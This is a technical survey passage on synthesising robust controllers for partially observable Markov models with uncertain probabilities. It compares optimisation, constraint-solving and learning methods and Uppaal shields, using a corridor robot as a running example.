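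For the corridor robot, the assumption most likely to fail is that errors in successive scans are independent, because a misleading shadow may cause the same error in every scan. In the extreme case, the second report always repeats the first, so the robot enters after two scans with only the information from one. Even if the scanner is right in exactly 85% of missions, the robot then succeeds with probability 0.98² × 0.85 = 0.816, which is below the 0.844 guaranteed under independence. Trials that each use a fresh scene would not reveal the problem, because they measure the scanner's accuracy correctly. The engineer could find it by scanning the same scene repeatedly, and then add the shadow to the model as part of the hidden state.

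## Synthesising robust controllers by optimisation and constraint solving

If trials show only that the corridor robot's scanner is correct with probability between 0.75 and 0.90, the three-node controller guarantees a 0.844 probability of achieving the goal, just short of the required 0.85. The robot can do better by waiting for more evidence. The table gives the worst-case success probabilities of several controllers, and their success probabilities if the scanner's accuracy is exactly 0.85.

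| Lead required before entering | Memory nodes | Guaranteed goal | Worst-case crash | Goal at accuracy 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.844 | 0.094 | 0.919 |
| 2 on one side, 3 on the other | 4 | 0.853 | 0.065 | 0.916 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.864 | 0.032 | 0.914 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.847 | 0.010 | 0.891 |

The best robust controller waits for a lead of three, which takes five memory nodes instead of three. No policy can guarantee a success probability above 0.864, because none does better against a scanner whose accuracy is always 0.75. The five-node controller also satisfies P≤0.05 [F crash], unlike the four-node one. At accuracy 0.85, robustness lowers the success probability from 0.919 to 0.914. A lead of three is better when the lower end of the accuracy interval is below about 0.83.

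The robot's problem is easy because the worst accuracy is 0.75 for all of these controllers. In most models, nature's worst choice depends on the controller, so a search has to deal with both at once.

### One problem for the policy and its worst case

In *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (2020), Suilen, Jansen and colleagues write the whole search for a memoryless randomised policy as one optimisation problem. This also covers controllers with a fixed number of nodes, because one can add the memory node to the state and let the policy choose the next node along with each action.

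The unknowns are σ(o,a), the probability of taking action a after observation o, and pₛ, a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal from state s. The initial state must have a value of at least 0.85. The other constraints are

$$p_s = 1 \text{ at the goal}, \qquad p_s = 0 \text{ where the goal is unreachable}, \qquad \sum_a \sigma(o,a) = 1, \qquad \sigma(o,a) > 0$$

$$p_s \;\le\; \sum_a \sigma(\text{obs}(s),a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\, p_{s'} \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}$$

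States with the same observation share the same σ. The published program leaves the condition pₛ = 0 implicit, but it is essential because a crash state that loops to itself satisfies p ≤ p for any p. Without the condition, the program could assign that state the value 1.

For the robot with five nodes, there are 15 combinations of node and report, each with three actions and five possible next nodes, which gives 225 unknown probabilities. There are 15¹⁵ (about 4 × 10¹⁷) deterministic controllers. Every action must have a positive probability so that the policy never removes a transition from the model. The robot's best controller is deterministic, so solutions of this program can come arbitrarily close to 0.864 without reaching it.

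The program is hard to solve for two reasons. The unknowns σ and p multiply each other, so the problem is not convex and a solver can get stuck at a locally optimal policy. The last line also represents infinitely many constraints, one for each transition function in the uncertainty set.

For other temporal logic specifications, Suilen and colleagues use Bouton and colleagues' reduction to reachability, which fails for some requirements on infinite behaviour.

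### Removing nature's infinitely many choices

For fixed σ and p, the right-hand side of the last constraint is linear in P, so its minimum lies at a vertex of the uncertainty set. Suilen and colleagues therefore keep one constraint for each combination of vertices. The uncertainty set for the robot's scan has only two vertices, but the one for the 20-sided die mentioned earlier has 184,756.

In *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020), Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues avoid the vertices. They first split states so that only the policy or only nature chooses in each one. When the robot decides to scan, it moves with certainty to an extra state where nature sets the accuracy. The constraint in such a state contains no policy unknowns, so it is linear in p.

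Suppose successor i has value qᵢ and its probability uᵢ must lie in [aᵢ, bᵢ]. Nature's best choice is then the solution of a small linear program, and linear programming duality turns its minimum into a maximum:

$$\min_{u} \sum_i u_i q_i \;=\; \max_{\nu} \Big[\, \nu + \sum_i a_i \max(q_i-\nu,\,0) - \sum_i b_i \max(\nu-q_i,\,0) \Big]$$

The original constraint requires p to be at most Σ uᵢqᵢ for *every* allowed u. By the equation, this holds exactly when p is at most the bracket for *some* number ν. The solver can treat ν as one more unknown and choose it itself. Two extra non-negative unknowns per successor replace the "max" terms, so the 20-sided die needs 41 new unknowns. (The constraint as printed by Cubuktepe and colleagues has signs that would let p grow without limit.)

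The robot's five-node controller illustrates the equation. When the reports are level, a correct report leads to a position worth 0.917 and a wrong one to a position worth 0.774. Their intervals are [0.735, 0.882] and [0.098, 0.245], and the mission ends with probability exactly 0.02. Taking ν = 0.8 gives

0.8 + 0.735 × 0.117 − 0.245 × 0.026 − 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.864,

which is the exact worst case. Taking ν = 0.5 gives 0.823, which is also a valid lower bound but a weaker one. Successors worth more than ν get their lower bound and those worth less get their upper bound, much as in the sorting procedure for interval MDPs.

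### Approximating the products

To handle the remaining products of σ and p, both groups start from a guess, replace each product with a simpler expression that is accurate near that guess, solve the simplified problem, and repeat from the new solution.

Suilen and colleagues use the convex-concave procedure. For a product yz it relies on the identity 2yz = (y + z)² − (y² + z²), and replaces (y + z)² by its tangent at the current guess. The tangent lies below the curve, so the result never overestimates the product. Cubuktepe and colleagues use sequential convex programming, which makes the whole expression linear:

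$$yz \;\approx\; \hat y z + \hat z y - \hat y \hat z$$

Here ŷ and ẑ are the current values, and the error is (y − ŷ)(z − ẑ). Suppose the robot currently scans with probability 0.5, the position after scanning has value 0.8, and the solver tries changing these to 0.6 and 0.75. The true product is 0.450. The convex-concave procedure gives 0.449 and the linear formula 0.455. A linear program is easier to solve, but its solution may overestimate the policy's performance.

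The algorithm of Cubuktepe and colleagues guards against this by checking each policy:

1. Fix the current policy and run robust model checking on the interval chain that it induces. This gives the policy's worst-case value.
2. If the value meets the threshold, stop and return the policy.
3. If the value beats that of the last accepted policy, accept the new one and widen the trust region, which limits how much each unknown may change in a round. Otherwise return to the last accepted policy and shrink the region.
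4. Linearise around the accepted policy and its computed values, solve the linear program, and go back to step 1.

The linear program can violate constraints by incurring large penalties, so it always has a solution. If the trust region becomes tiny before any policy meets the threshold, the algorithm returns its last policy anyway, and the user can try another starting point.

Suilen and colleagues also run robust value iteration in every round. This check often ends the search early, because a policy may already satisfy the specification while the approximation still shows small violations. *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) applied both procedures to MDPs with unknown parameters. Combining them with model checking improved running time and scalability by several orders of magnitude over using the same methods as black boxes.

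The check lets nature choose separately at each memory node, so it scores the test-wall controller from the previous section at 0.147, although the controller guarantees 0.490 for any fixed accuracy. An optimiser that uses the lower number is therefore unlikely to find such a controller.

### Aircraft and spacecraft

Suilen and colleagues tested memoryless policies on a model of a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot. The model has 175,861 states and 1,905 observations. In the exact version, an observation is correct with probability 0.95, and the robust versions replace this probability with an interval. The table shows the solver time needed to find a policy that avoids a collision with at least the given probability. Each run had a one-hour time limit.

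| Threshold | Exactly 0.95 | [0.90, 0.95] | [0.75, 0.95] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 s | 40 s | 107 s |
| 0.93 | 137 s | 637 s | 1,314 s |
| 0.95 | 274 s | 1,476 s | none found |
| 0.97 | 340 s | none found | none found |

Both intervals produce programs with about 399,000 constraints, compared with 214,000 for the exact model. The wider interval takes longer because the procedure needs more rounds, up to 143 instead of 67 at the threshold 0.93. Where the procedure found no policy, a suitable one may still exist.

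On a network scheduling problem with 38,719 states and 9,743 observations, the number of rounds did not depend on the uncertainty. Every run finished in under six minutes.

Cubuktepe and colleagues considered a spacecraft that moves between 36 orbits to avoid other objects. The probabilities of switching orbit successfully and of locating an object correctly lie between 0.50 and 0.95. Without memory, the model has 36,048 states, and the policy they plotted changes orbit 17 times in 375 steps. With five memory nodes, the model has 349,480 states, and the resulting policy changes orbit four times in 188 steps and is more likely to avoid a close encounter.

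They also optimised policies for the exact probabilities and then tested them on the uncertain model. The probability of a close encounter rose by up to 60 percentage points, and all of these policies failed the specification. Computing robust policies took roughly ten times as long.

Their largest model, another aircraft problem, has 476,009 states. The probability that the intruder accelerates in a particular direction lies in [0.2, 0.8], [0.3, 0.7] or [0.4, 0.6], and the method found a policy within minutes in each case. The paper lists success probabilities of 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76 for these intervals, respectively. This order is almost certainly reversed, because a policy that guarantees 0.997 on the widest interval guarantees at least as much on the narrower ones inside it. A policy built for the narrowest interval achieved only 0.55 on the widest.

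The vertex-enumeration method ran out of memory on this model and on all the spacecraft models except the smallest. On that one it did slightly better than the newer method, so the advantage of duality is that it can handle larger models. Suilen (2025), in *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, presents both algorithms as ways of solving the same nonlinear problem.

More memory does not always help. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs* (2024) compared the expected costs of the linearising method with three and nine nodes on other benchmarks. The cost was 116.0 with three nodes and 116.6 with nine on an aircraft problem, and it rose from 38.0 to 39.8 on a pursuit problem. Any three-node controller is also a nine-node controller with unused nodes, so the nine-node search must have stopped at a worse local optimum. A learning-based method found a controller with cost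 102 on the aircraft problem, so both of the linearising method's controllers were some way from optimal there.

The robot example points to one way this could happen. Cubuktepe and colleagues start from a policy that chooses uniformly at random. If the memory updates are also unknowns, all nodes initially behave identically and have equal values, so changing the updates doesn't improve the objective of the first linear program. How the controller later uses its memory depends on how the solver breaks ties.

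### Searching with a constraint solver

An SMT solver decides whether variables can take values that make a logical formula true. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, combine the SMT solver Z3 with Storm in a method called SMPMC. It searches deterministic controllers of a fixed size, and it replaces the interval by a finite list of possible models, as in a hidden-model POMDP. The question becomes

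$$\exists x \;\forall y :\; \tau(x,y) \rightarrow \text{viable}(x,y)$$

The variables x encode the controller, with one choice for each node and observation, and y selects the model. The formula τ contains any further constraints. "Viable" means that the Markov chain for x and y meets the threshold, which Storm determines by model checking.

Z3 fixes the variables one at a time. After each step, Storm builds an MDP that leaves the undecided choices open, as PAYNT does for a family of controllers. If the MDP's maximum value is below the threshold, Z3 records a clause that rules out the combination of choices fixed so far.

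The robot's one-node controllers have three variables, one for each of "no report yet", "left" and "right". Suppose Z3 has assigned scanning again to "right" and then assigns entering the left corridor to "no report yet". Storm finds a maximum of 0.5, below the threshold of 0.85. SMPMC then lists the variables that matter in the reachable part of the MDP. The variable for "right" is not among them, so the learned clause forbids only the choice for "no report yet". PAYNT can reach the same conclusion from a failed controller, but finding the general reason for a failure is NP-hard in its approach. SMPMC only needs to search the MDP's graph, though the clause it learns may be longer than necessary.

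Robustness adds a second loop, in which Z3 proposes a controller and then looks for a model on the list where that controller fails. With five nodes and the accuracies 0.75 and 0.90 on the list, Z3 might first propose a controller that waits for a lead of two. This controller succeeds with probability 0.941 at accuracy 0.90 but only 0.844 at 0.75, so Z3 learns a clause that excludes it and possibly others. A controller that waits for a lead of three succeeds with probability 0.926 at accuracy 0.90 and 0.864 at 0.75, so it passes on both models.

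Checking the two ends is enough for this controller, but not for all. The test-wall controller does worst at an accuracy of 0.5, halfway between the ends of its interval. A controller that SMPMC accepts for a list of models therefore needs a separate check on the interval between them.

### Constraints on the controller, and results against PAYNT

The formula τ can require, for example, that the policy be a decision tree with a given number of nodes. In one benchmark, a robot on a 6 × 6 grid must collect four rocks whose positions depend on the model, and it slips to the left of its direction of travel 10% of the time. An earlier search had failed to find a single policy that works for all positions. SMPMC found one with a five-node tree in about four minutes, after proving within 20 seconds that trees with one or three nodes cannot work. The policy uses the slipping to spiral through the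 grid until it has visited every cell.

Heck and colleagues compared SMPMC with a version of PAYNT extended to handle several models, and with Z3 given a single large formula. Each run had 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory. The table shows how many benchmarks each method solved, including those where no suitable controller exists.

| Problem | Benchmarks | SMPMC | Best PAYNT mode | Z3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
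| Constrained and robust | 112 | 77 | not supported | 24 |
| Constrained, one model | 72 | 54 | 54 | 31 |
| Robust, no further constraints | 82 | 43 | 43 | 7 |
| Neither | 106 | 88 | 86 | 30 |

On robust problems without further constraints, SMPMC and PAYNT each solved 16 benchmarks that the other did not, so running both is worthwhile. SMPMC's clearest advantage is on problems that combine robustness with constraints, which PAYNT cannot handle.

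The difficulty of synthesis depends less on the number of states than on the number of choices. SMPMC solved a power-management model with 1.65 million states and 43 million candidates in under a minute, but timed out on a drone model with 1,226 states and about 10¹¹³ candidates, which PAYNT solved in four seconds. For robust synthesis, SMPMC solved a box-pushing problem with 20,880 states at two thresholds. It took 55 seconds at the threshold where a solution exists and 363 seconds at the one where none does, while PAYNT timed out on both. Adding memory to the controller quickly makes synthesis harder. On an obstacle maze with only 93 states, SMPMC proved in 15 seconds that no two-node controller works for all the models, but every tool timed out with three nodes.

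### Optimal or merely valid

Latha and colleagues proved that the threshold problem for robust POMDPs is undecidable, so no method can always find the best robust policy. The methods in this section differ in how close they come to doing so.

| Method | Controllers | Uncertainty | What a result establishes | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex-concave procedure | randomised, memoryless | intervals | policy meets the threshold | 175,861 states |
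| Sequential convex programming | randomised, fixed memory | intervals | policy meets the threshold | 476,009 states |
| SMPMC | deterministic, fixed memory | finite list of models | policy meets the threshold, or none of this size does | 20,880 states (robust) |

Only SMPMC can show that no controller in its search space meets the threshold, up to the numerical precision of its model checking (10⁻⁴ in the experiments). A user can find the best controller of a given size by raising the threshold until SMPMC shows that none meets it. A randomised controller of the same size may still do better, as the coin toss does for a robot without a scanner.

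Upper bounds like those of Krale and colleagues can show how much the results of the two convex methods could still improve. In the aircraft problem, the linearising method reached a cost of 116, and no policy can have a cost below 94, the optimum when the state is visible.

An optimal policy, among all possible policies, can be computed exactly when the task has a deadline and the list of models is finite. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives a polynomial-space algorithm for this case and a faster one for practical use. For example, with a deadline of 20 scans, such an algorithm could find the robot's best policy for the accuracies 0.75 and 0.90 without fixing the number of memory nodes in advance.

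## Learning robust controllers and verifying the result

The optimisation methods of the previous section fix a controller's memory before they search, and extra memory can leave them with a worse result. A neural network avoids that choice, because training shapes what it remembers as well as how it acts. Networks come without guarantees, however, so several recent methods use learning only to propose policies and leave the guarantee to a model checker. They repeat four steps:

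1. Train a policy on one or more models from the uncertainty set.
2. Turn the policy into a finite-state controller, unless it already is one.
3. Run a model checker to compute the controller's worst-case value and to find a model on which it does badly.
4. Train again on that model.

The loop ends after a fixed time or once the controller meets the threshold, and returns the best controller found. Bad training wastes time but cannot produce a false guarantee, because step 3 computes the value.

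### Why the network has to become a controller

A recurrent neural network stores its memory as a vector of numbers. After each observation, it computes a new vector and uses it to assign a probability to each action. Running the network on a POMDP produces a Markov chain on pairs of a system state and a vector, much as a controller produces a chain on pairs of a system state and a memory node. But almost every new history leads to a new vector, so the chain keeps growing and the model checker has no manageable set of equations to solve.

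The remaining option is simulation, but its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, as Kraske and colleagues point out. Suppose a network has learned to wait for a lead of three reports, so that the corridor robot reaches its goal with probability 0.864 when the scanner's accuracy is 0.75. After 512 simulated missions, the 99% margin of error is about 0.04, too wide to show that the network satisfies P≥0.85 [¬crash U goal]. Narrowing the margin to 0.014 takes about 4,000 missions, all run at a single scanner accuracy.

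Extraction replaces the vectors with a few memory nodes. According to Hudák and colleagues, Steven Carr and co-workers were the first to extract controllers from recurrent networks to verify POMDP policies, in work from 2019 to 2021. They trained the network on policies for the fully visible MDP. A simple way to extract a controller is to collect the vectors from simulated runs and group similar ones, with each group becoming a node. Feeding the centre of each group into the network with each possible observation then gives the action probabilities and the next node. The learner of Bork and colleagues, which builds a controller by querying Storm's policy, could also be used here, since it works with any policy it can query.

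The robot's network only has to remember the lead, so five groups reproduce the five-node controller and its guarantee of 0.864. With three nodes, extraction must merge "ahead by one" with "ahead by two". At accuracy 0.75, when one side is ahead and the next report agrees with it, the network enters a corridor 41% of the time. When the report disagrees, the lead returns to zero 67% of the time. A three-node controller that randomises with these frequencies guarantees only 0.822 and crashes with probability up to 0.072. It therefore fails both P≥0.85 [¬crash U goal] and P≤0.05 [F crash], although the network satisfies both.

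### Imitating a planner on the worst model

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to interval POMDPs with the rFSCNet algorithm. In each round, a fast approximate planner solves one POMDP from the uncertainty set. The algorithm records the planner's choices in 256 simulated runs, trains the network to reproduce them, and extracts a controller. PRISM then computes the controller's worst-case value by robust value iteration.

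The default planner, QMDP, picks the action that would be best if the state became visible after the next step. This is cheap but can be badly wrong about information, as the robot shows when the accuracy lies between 0.75 and 0.90:

1. rFSCNet starts in the middle of the interval, at 0.825. QMDP values a scan at 0.98, the chance of surviving it, because it assumes that the robot will then know where the obstacle is. It therefore enters only when its belief exceeds 0.98. A lead of two gives 0.957 and a lead of three gives 0.991, so it waits for three.
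2. If the network and the extraction copy this exactly, PRISM returns a guarantee of 0.864, with the worst case at accuracy 0.75.
3. At 0.75, a lead of three gives a belief of only 0.964, so QMDP now waits for a lead of four. The new controller guarantees 0.847 and misses the threshold.

Training on the worst model has made the controller worse, and the loop succeeds only because it keeps the earlier controller. If the robot could also wait without risk, QMDP would assign waiting a value of 1 and never enter a corridor. Galesloot and colleagues also tried the fast informed bound, a planner that takes the next observation into account. It made little difference in their experiments, and for the robot it makes the same choices as QMDP.

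The robust check lets nature choose a distribution separately at each memory node, but the next round of training needs one POMDP, with a single distribution for each state and action. rFSCNet finds this POMDP with a linear program that maximizes the sum of expected costs over all memory nodes, weighting each node equally regardless of how often the controller visits it.

The swapped-wires example shows how this can fail. The controller follows the scanner's reports in one node and reverses them in another, and the scanner's accuracy may lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85. Every choice of accuracy at the corridors gives the same total, because one node gains exactly what the other loses. The linear program may therefore return any of these choices, although the worst fixed accuracy is 0.5. The guarantee still holds because it comes from the robust check, but the next round may train against the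 wrong model.

Galesloot and colleagues argue that the loop would converge to a local optimum if each new controller improved on the last and each chosen model were the worst one for that controller. Neither condition is guaranteed, because training the network may not improve the controller and the linear program may not choose the worst model.

They tested rFSCNet on four problems: avoiding a collision with another aircraft, getting past patrols (Avoid), reaching a destination ahead of a faster pursuer (Evade), and meeting another robot before it leaves the area (Intercept). The table gives the median worst-case cost over 20 runs, where lower is better. "Bottleneck" is an extraction method that compresses each memory vector with a second small network.

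| Problem | States | Worst-model training, grouping | Worst-model training, bottleneck | Middle model only, bottleneck | Optimum if state visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 13,552 | 103.30 | 102.95 | 105.91 | 94.24 |
| Avoid | 10,225 | 18.51 | 20.19 | 18.83 | 18.05 |
| Evade | 4,261 | 37.61 | 37.96 | 36.64 | 31.19 |
| Intercept | 4,802 | 56.20 | 79.71 | 110.47 | 16.99 |

With the same extraction method, training on worst-case models gave better results on Aircraft and Intercept but worse results on Avoid and Evade. In Evade, ignoring the uncertainty apparently does little harm.

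rFSCNet did better than the three-node linearising method of Cubuktepe and colleagues on every problem except Intercept, which depends on gathering information, where QMDP is weak. With nine nodes, the linearising method did worse than rFSCNet on all four problems. rFSCNet's results on Aircraft and Evade barely changed as the node limit rose from 3 to 16, so learning the memory avoids the trouble that extra nodes cause for the optimiser. However, rFSCNet was slower, taking 1.3 to 9 times as long as the three-node linearising method in its slowest configuration. Most of that time went into the robust check.

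### Following the gradient on a list of models

In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) train a controller directly, so they don't need to extract one from a learned policy. Their algorithm, RFPG, adjusts the probabilities of a randomised controller for a finite list of possible models. It finds the model on which the current controller performs worst and solves a system of linear equations to compute how the value on that model changes with each parameter. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that improves the value. After ten steps it looks for the worst model again.

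For the robot without a scanner and with two models, one for each position of the obstacle, the best guarantee is 0.5, which it gets by tossing a coin. Suppose the controller starts by entering the right corridor with probability 0.8. With plain gradient steps of size 0.1 (RFPG's implementation adds momentum), its guarantee over the first rounds is 0.20, 0.26, 0.35 and 0.465. The guarantee then drops to 0.41, because ten steps move the probability of entering right below 0.5, and afterwards it alternates between 0.465 and 0.41. RFPG therefore returns the best controller it has seen, not the last. A method that solved each worst model completely would switch between always entering right and always entering left, and its guarantee would be 0 every time.

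The largest benchmark has about 131,000 models, too many to check one by one to find the worst. RFPG combines the models into a single MDP, merging the parts they share and letting nature choose among the variants. For example, if the robot's models differed only in the scanner's accuracy, entering a corridor would appear once and scanning would appear once per accuracy. PAYNT searches this MDP by analyzing whole families of models at once, as it does with families of controllers.

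None of the other methods could handle the full lists, so each trained on ten models drawn from them. Of these four baselines, two ran SAYNT and two ran ordinary gradient ascent. Each either solved the ten models separately and kept the most robust policy, or solved one POMDP that starts in a random one of the ten. The table compares the best of the four with RFPG, which trained on the whole list. All values are guarantees over the whole list, averaged over ten samples, and a ratio above 1 means that the baseline did better.

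| Benchmark | Models | States | Best baseline relative to RFPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 2 obstacles | 81 | 299 | 0.94 |
| Network scheduling | 140 | about 4,000 | 1.07 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | about 13,000 | 1.10 |
| Mars rover | about 6,000 | 86 | 0.80 |
| Grid, 5 obstacles | about 12,000 | 380 | 0.81 |
| Power management | about 131,000 | 737 | 0.64 |

RFPG's advantage grows with the number of models. When there are few, ten samples probably include the ones that matter. RFPG's loss to the baseline on Avoid is uncertain, since the baseline's ratio has a standard error of 0.43. RFPG did better on Avoid on average when it trained on ten models instead of 1,600, perhaps because evaluating a poor initial controller on all 1,600 left little time to improve it.

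On the grid with five obstacles, where a crash adds 100 to the cost, a controller trained with ordinary gradient ascent on one layout had a cost of about 24 on that layout and 431 on the worst one. RFPG's controller had a cost of at most 206 across all 12,000 layouts. Choosing a random model in each round instead of the worst one gave competitive results on network scheduling but much worse and erratic results on power management.

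### Reinforcement learning for larger state spaces

Each RFPG gradient step involves the whole state space, which becomes too slow for models with tens of thousands of states. Lexpop, by Hudák and colleagues, returns to a recurrent network and trains it by reinforcement learning, using rewards from simulated runs. The network learns without access to the transition probabilities, which Lexpop uses only for simulation and verification.

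Storm's simulation was too slow to produce the number of runs that training needs. Lexpop instead uses Storm to convert the PRISM file into sparse arrays of transitions, and a separate simulator then runs 256 copies of the system in parallel. The training rewards differ from the specification. For reachability tasks, the network gets 40 points for reaching the target, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.995 per step. The final check on the controller uses the original, undiscounted specification, so a poorly chosen reward can only lower the result.

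Hudák and colleagues compare two ways to extract a controller, both of which need only samples of the network's behaviour:

- **Alergia** arranges the sampled histories in a tree and merges those after which the network's choices do not differ by a statistical test. If the network behaves exactly like some finite controller, Alergia finds that controller in the limit of unlimited data. The user cannot easily control how many nodes result.
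- **A self-interpretable network** imitates the original one but has to pass its memory through a layer with one entry per node. During training each step blends the nodes smoothly, so that gradients exist, and the blend gradually sharpens towards a single choice. The user sets the maximum number of nodes.

On single POMDPs, Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, giving each about half an hour. Higher values in the table are better, and the last column gives Storm's exact values for self-interpretable controllers with at most three nodes.

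| Problem | States | SAYNT | Lexpop's network, simulated | Lexpop's controller, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| Network, smaller | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −7.70 |
| Network, larger | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

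SAYNT clearly outperformed Lexpop on Rocks, where it benefits from knowing the model. On the large models, SAYNT relied mainly on an initial memoryless policy and could not improve it in the time available. The extracted controllers performed almost as well as the networks.

Given a list of models, Lexpop keeps every worst model that PAYNT has found and trains on all of them, giving the latest the most weight. With three models in the collection, the 256 simulators are split roughly 164, 66 and 26. Lexpop keeps the older models because a network trained only on the newest one might forget how to handle the previous one. The next table compares average guarantees after an hour, again with self-interpretable controllers.

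| Problem | Models | States | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.24 | 294.68 |
| Grid, 5 obstacles | 12,000 | 380 | −205.05 | −218.29 |
| Network scheduling | 140 | 4,000 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | −174.23 | −163.15 |
| Drone | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Avoid, larger | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228.42 | −170.53 |
| Moving obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,113.79 | −86.86 |

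RFPG beat Lexpop on the two smallest state spaces, and its best run on Avoid was marginally better than Lexpop's. Lexpop's widest leads need some discounting, because Hudák and colleagues had to limit RFPG's controllers to a single node on the drone and moving-obstacle models. With more nodes, RFPG could not finish its first iteration. They also left out the power-management benchmark, RFPG's main demonstration with 131,000 models, because it has no observation features. RFPG seems better suited to problems with many small models, and Lexpop to those with large state spaces.

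Extracting a controller loses more performance when the policy has to work across many models, since its memory must help to identify the model as well as the state. On the larger Avoid problem, the performance gap between the network and the controller widened during training. When Hudák and colleagues removed the memory limit, the imitating network matched the original, so the ten-node limit caused the gap.

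### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee applies only to the extracted controller. An engineer who deployed the drone's network because it scored 0.61 in simulation, against the controller's 0.58, would be relying on an estimate instead of a verified value.

rFSCNet's guarantee covers every model within the intervals, whereas those of RFPG and Lexpop cover only the models on their lists. A list can include every possibility when there are finitely many, as with the layouts of obstacles on a grid. A sensor's accuracy can take any value in an interval, so the controller still needs a separate check on the whole interval.

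The analysis of Kraske and colleagues requires a finite controller as input, so an engineer can apply it after learning one to measure the remaining margin. The robot's five-node controller meets the 0.85 threshold down to an accuracy of about 0.733, and the three-node controller meets it down to 0.756.

The gap between a learned controller and the best possible one is usually unknown. On Intercept, rFSCNet's best run had a cost of 34.95 and its median run 56.20, while the optimum with visible states is 16.99. The best run's cost might therefore be about twice the optimum under partial observability, or close to it. Hudák and colleagues give no upper bounds for their large models, so it is unclear whether 0.58 is a good result for the drone.

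## Safety strategies and shields, in Uppaal and under partial observation

The guarantees so far cover a finished controller. A shield instead acts while the system runs, blocking any action that would leave the system without a guaranteed way to meet the specification, and the policy chooses among the rest. The policy can be a neural network or still be learning, because the guarantee covers every policy that obeys the shield. Uppaal, a family of tools for systems in which timing matters, builds controllers on the same principle when the state is visible.

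### Timed games in Uppaal

Uppaal's basic model is the timed automaton, a finite graph of locations together with clocks, real-valued variables that all grow at the same rate. Conditions on the clocks limit when the system may take an edge and how long it may stay in a location, and taking an edge may reset clocks to zero. A timed game divides the edges between a controller and its environment. A stochastic timed game also assigns probabilities to the environment's choices and delays.

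Uppaal Tiga solves timed games. For the query `control: A[] safe`, it either returns a strategy that keeps `safe` true whatever the environment does or shows that none exists. According to Uppaal's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, this strategy is permissive, meaning it is in effect the union of all strategies that satisfy the query. It may therefore offer several actions in a state and may include endless loops. Uppaal Stratego then learns which of the permitted actions work best.

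Suppose the corridor robot's scanner either identifies the blocked corridor or returns no reading, and scans no longer risk ending the mission. Each scan takes 2 to 3 seconds. The robot can also call an operator, who always steers it to the goal but may take up to 30 seconds. The robot must never crash and must reach the goal within 60 seconds.

1. Tiga treats the length and result of each scan as moves of the environment. Its strategy permits entering a corridor only after a scan has shown it to be open. It permits starting a scan only in the first 27 seconds, because a later one might end without a reading when it is too late to call the operator.
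2. Stratego simulates the model with its probabilities and learns the fastest strategy within Tiga's. The query has the form `minE(time) [<=60] : <> goal under Safe`, where `Safe` is the name of Tiga's strategy. The best choice is to keep scanning. If scan lengths are uniformly distributed and each scan gives a reading with probability 0.85, this takes 2.9 seconds on average.

The 60-second limit is guaranteed symbolically, so it holds for every possible sequence of scan lengths and results. If the chance of a reading fell to 0.5, the average time would rise to 5 seconds but the limit would still hold. The guarantee would fail if a scan could take 4 seconds. The average time is a statistical estimate from simulated runs and depends on the probabilities in the model.

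Tiga ignores how unlikely a move is. If, as before, each scan had a 0.02 chance of ending the mission, Tiga's strategy would forbid scanning and always call the operator.

Uppaal's cruise-control example follows the same two steps. Symbolic techniques produce a controller that keeps a safe distance from the car in front, and statistical techniques then optimise it for maximum progress.

### A shield built from simulations

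Reachability is undecidable in general for systems with more complicated dynamics than clocks. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) therefore approximates the game by simulation. It divides the state space into cells, simulates each action from sample points in every cell, and records the cells where the runs arrive. It then discards unsafe cells, and repeatedly discards any cell in which every action may lead to a discarded one. The shield permits the actions that lead only to the remaining cells.

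In the main example, a player must keep a ball bouncing and decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it. The grid over velocity, height and mode has 1.43 million cells. Coshy computed the shield in 218 seconds and compressed it to 2,972 regions in another 53. Without a shield, Stratego minimised the number of hits by never hitting the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 simulated runs. With the shield, it learned a strategy that hit the ball about 35 times in 120 seconds, and none of 10,000 runs was unsafe.

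With 99% confidence, the probability of failure is therefore below 0.00053. This guarantee is weaker than Tiga's, because the game lacks any transition that the simulations did not produce. The choice of grid also matters a lot. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its energy instead of its height, 1,300 cells and five seconds were enough.

### When the controller sees only part of the state

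Whether a controller with limited sensors can win a timed game is also undecidable in general. Cassez, David and colleagues made the problem decidable in *Timed Control with Observation Based and Stuttering Invariant Strategies* by adding two restrictions. The controller observes only a fixed, finite list of conditions on the locations and clocks, and it may change its action only when the value of one of these conditions changes. The algorithm tracks the set of states consistent with the observations so far, much like a belief support, and solves a finite game over these sets.

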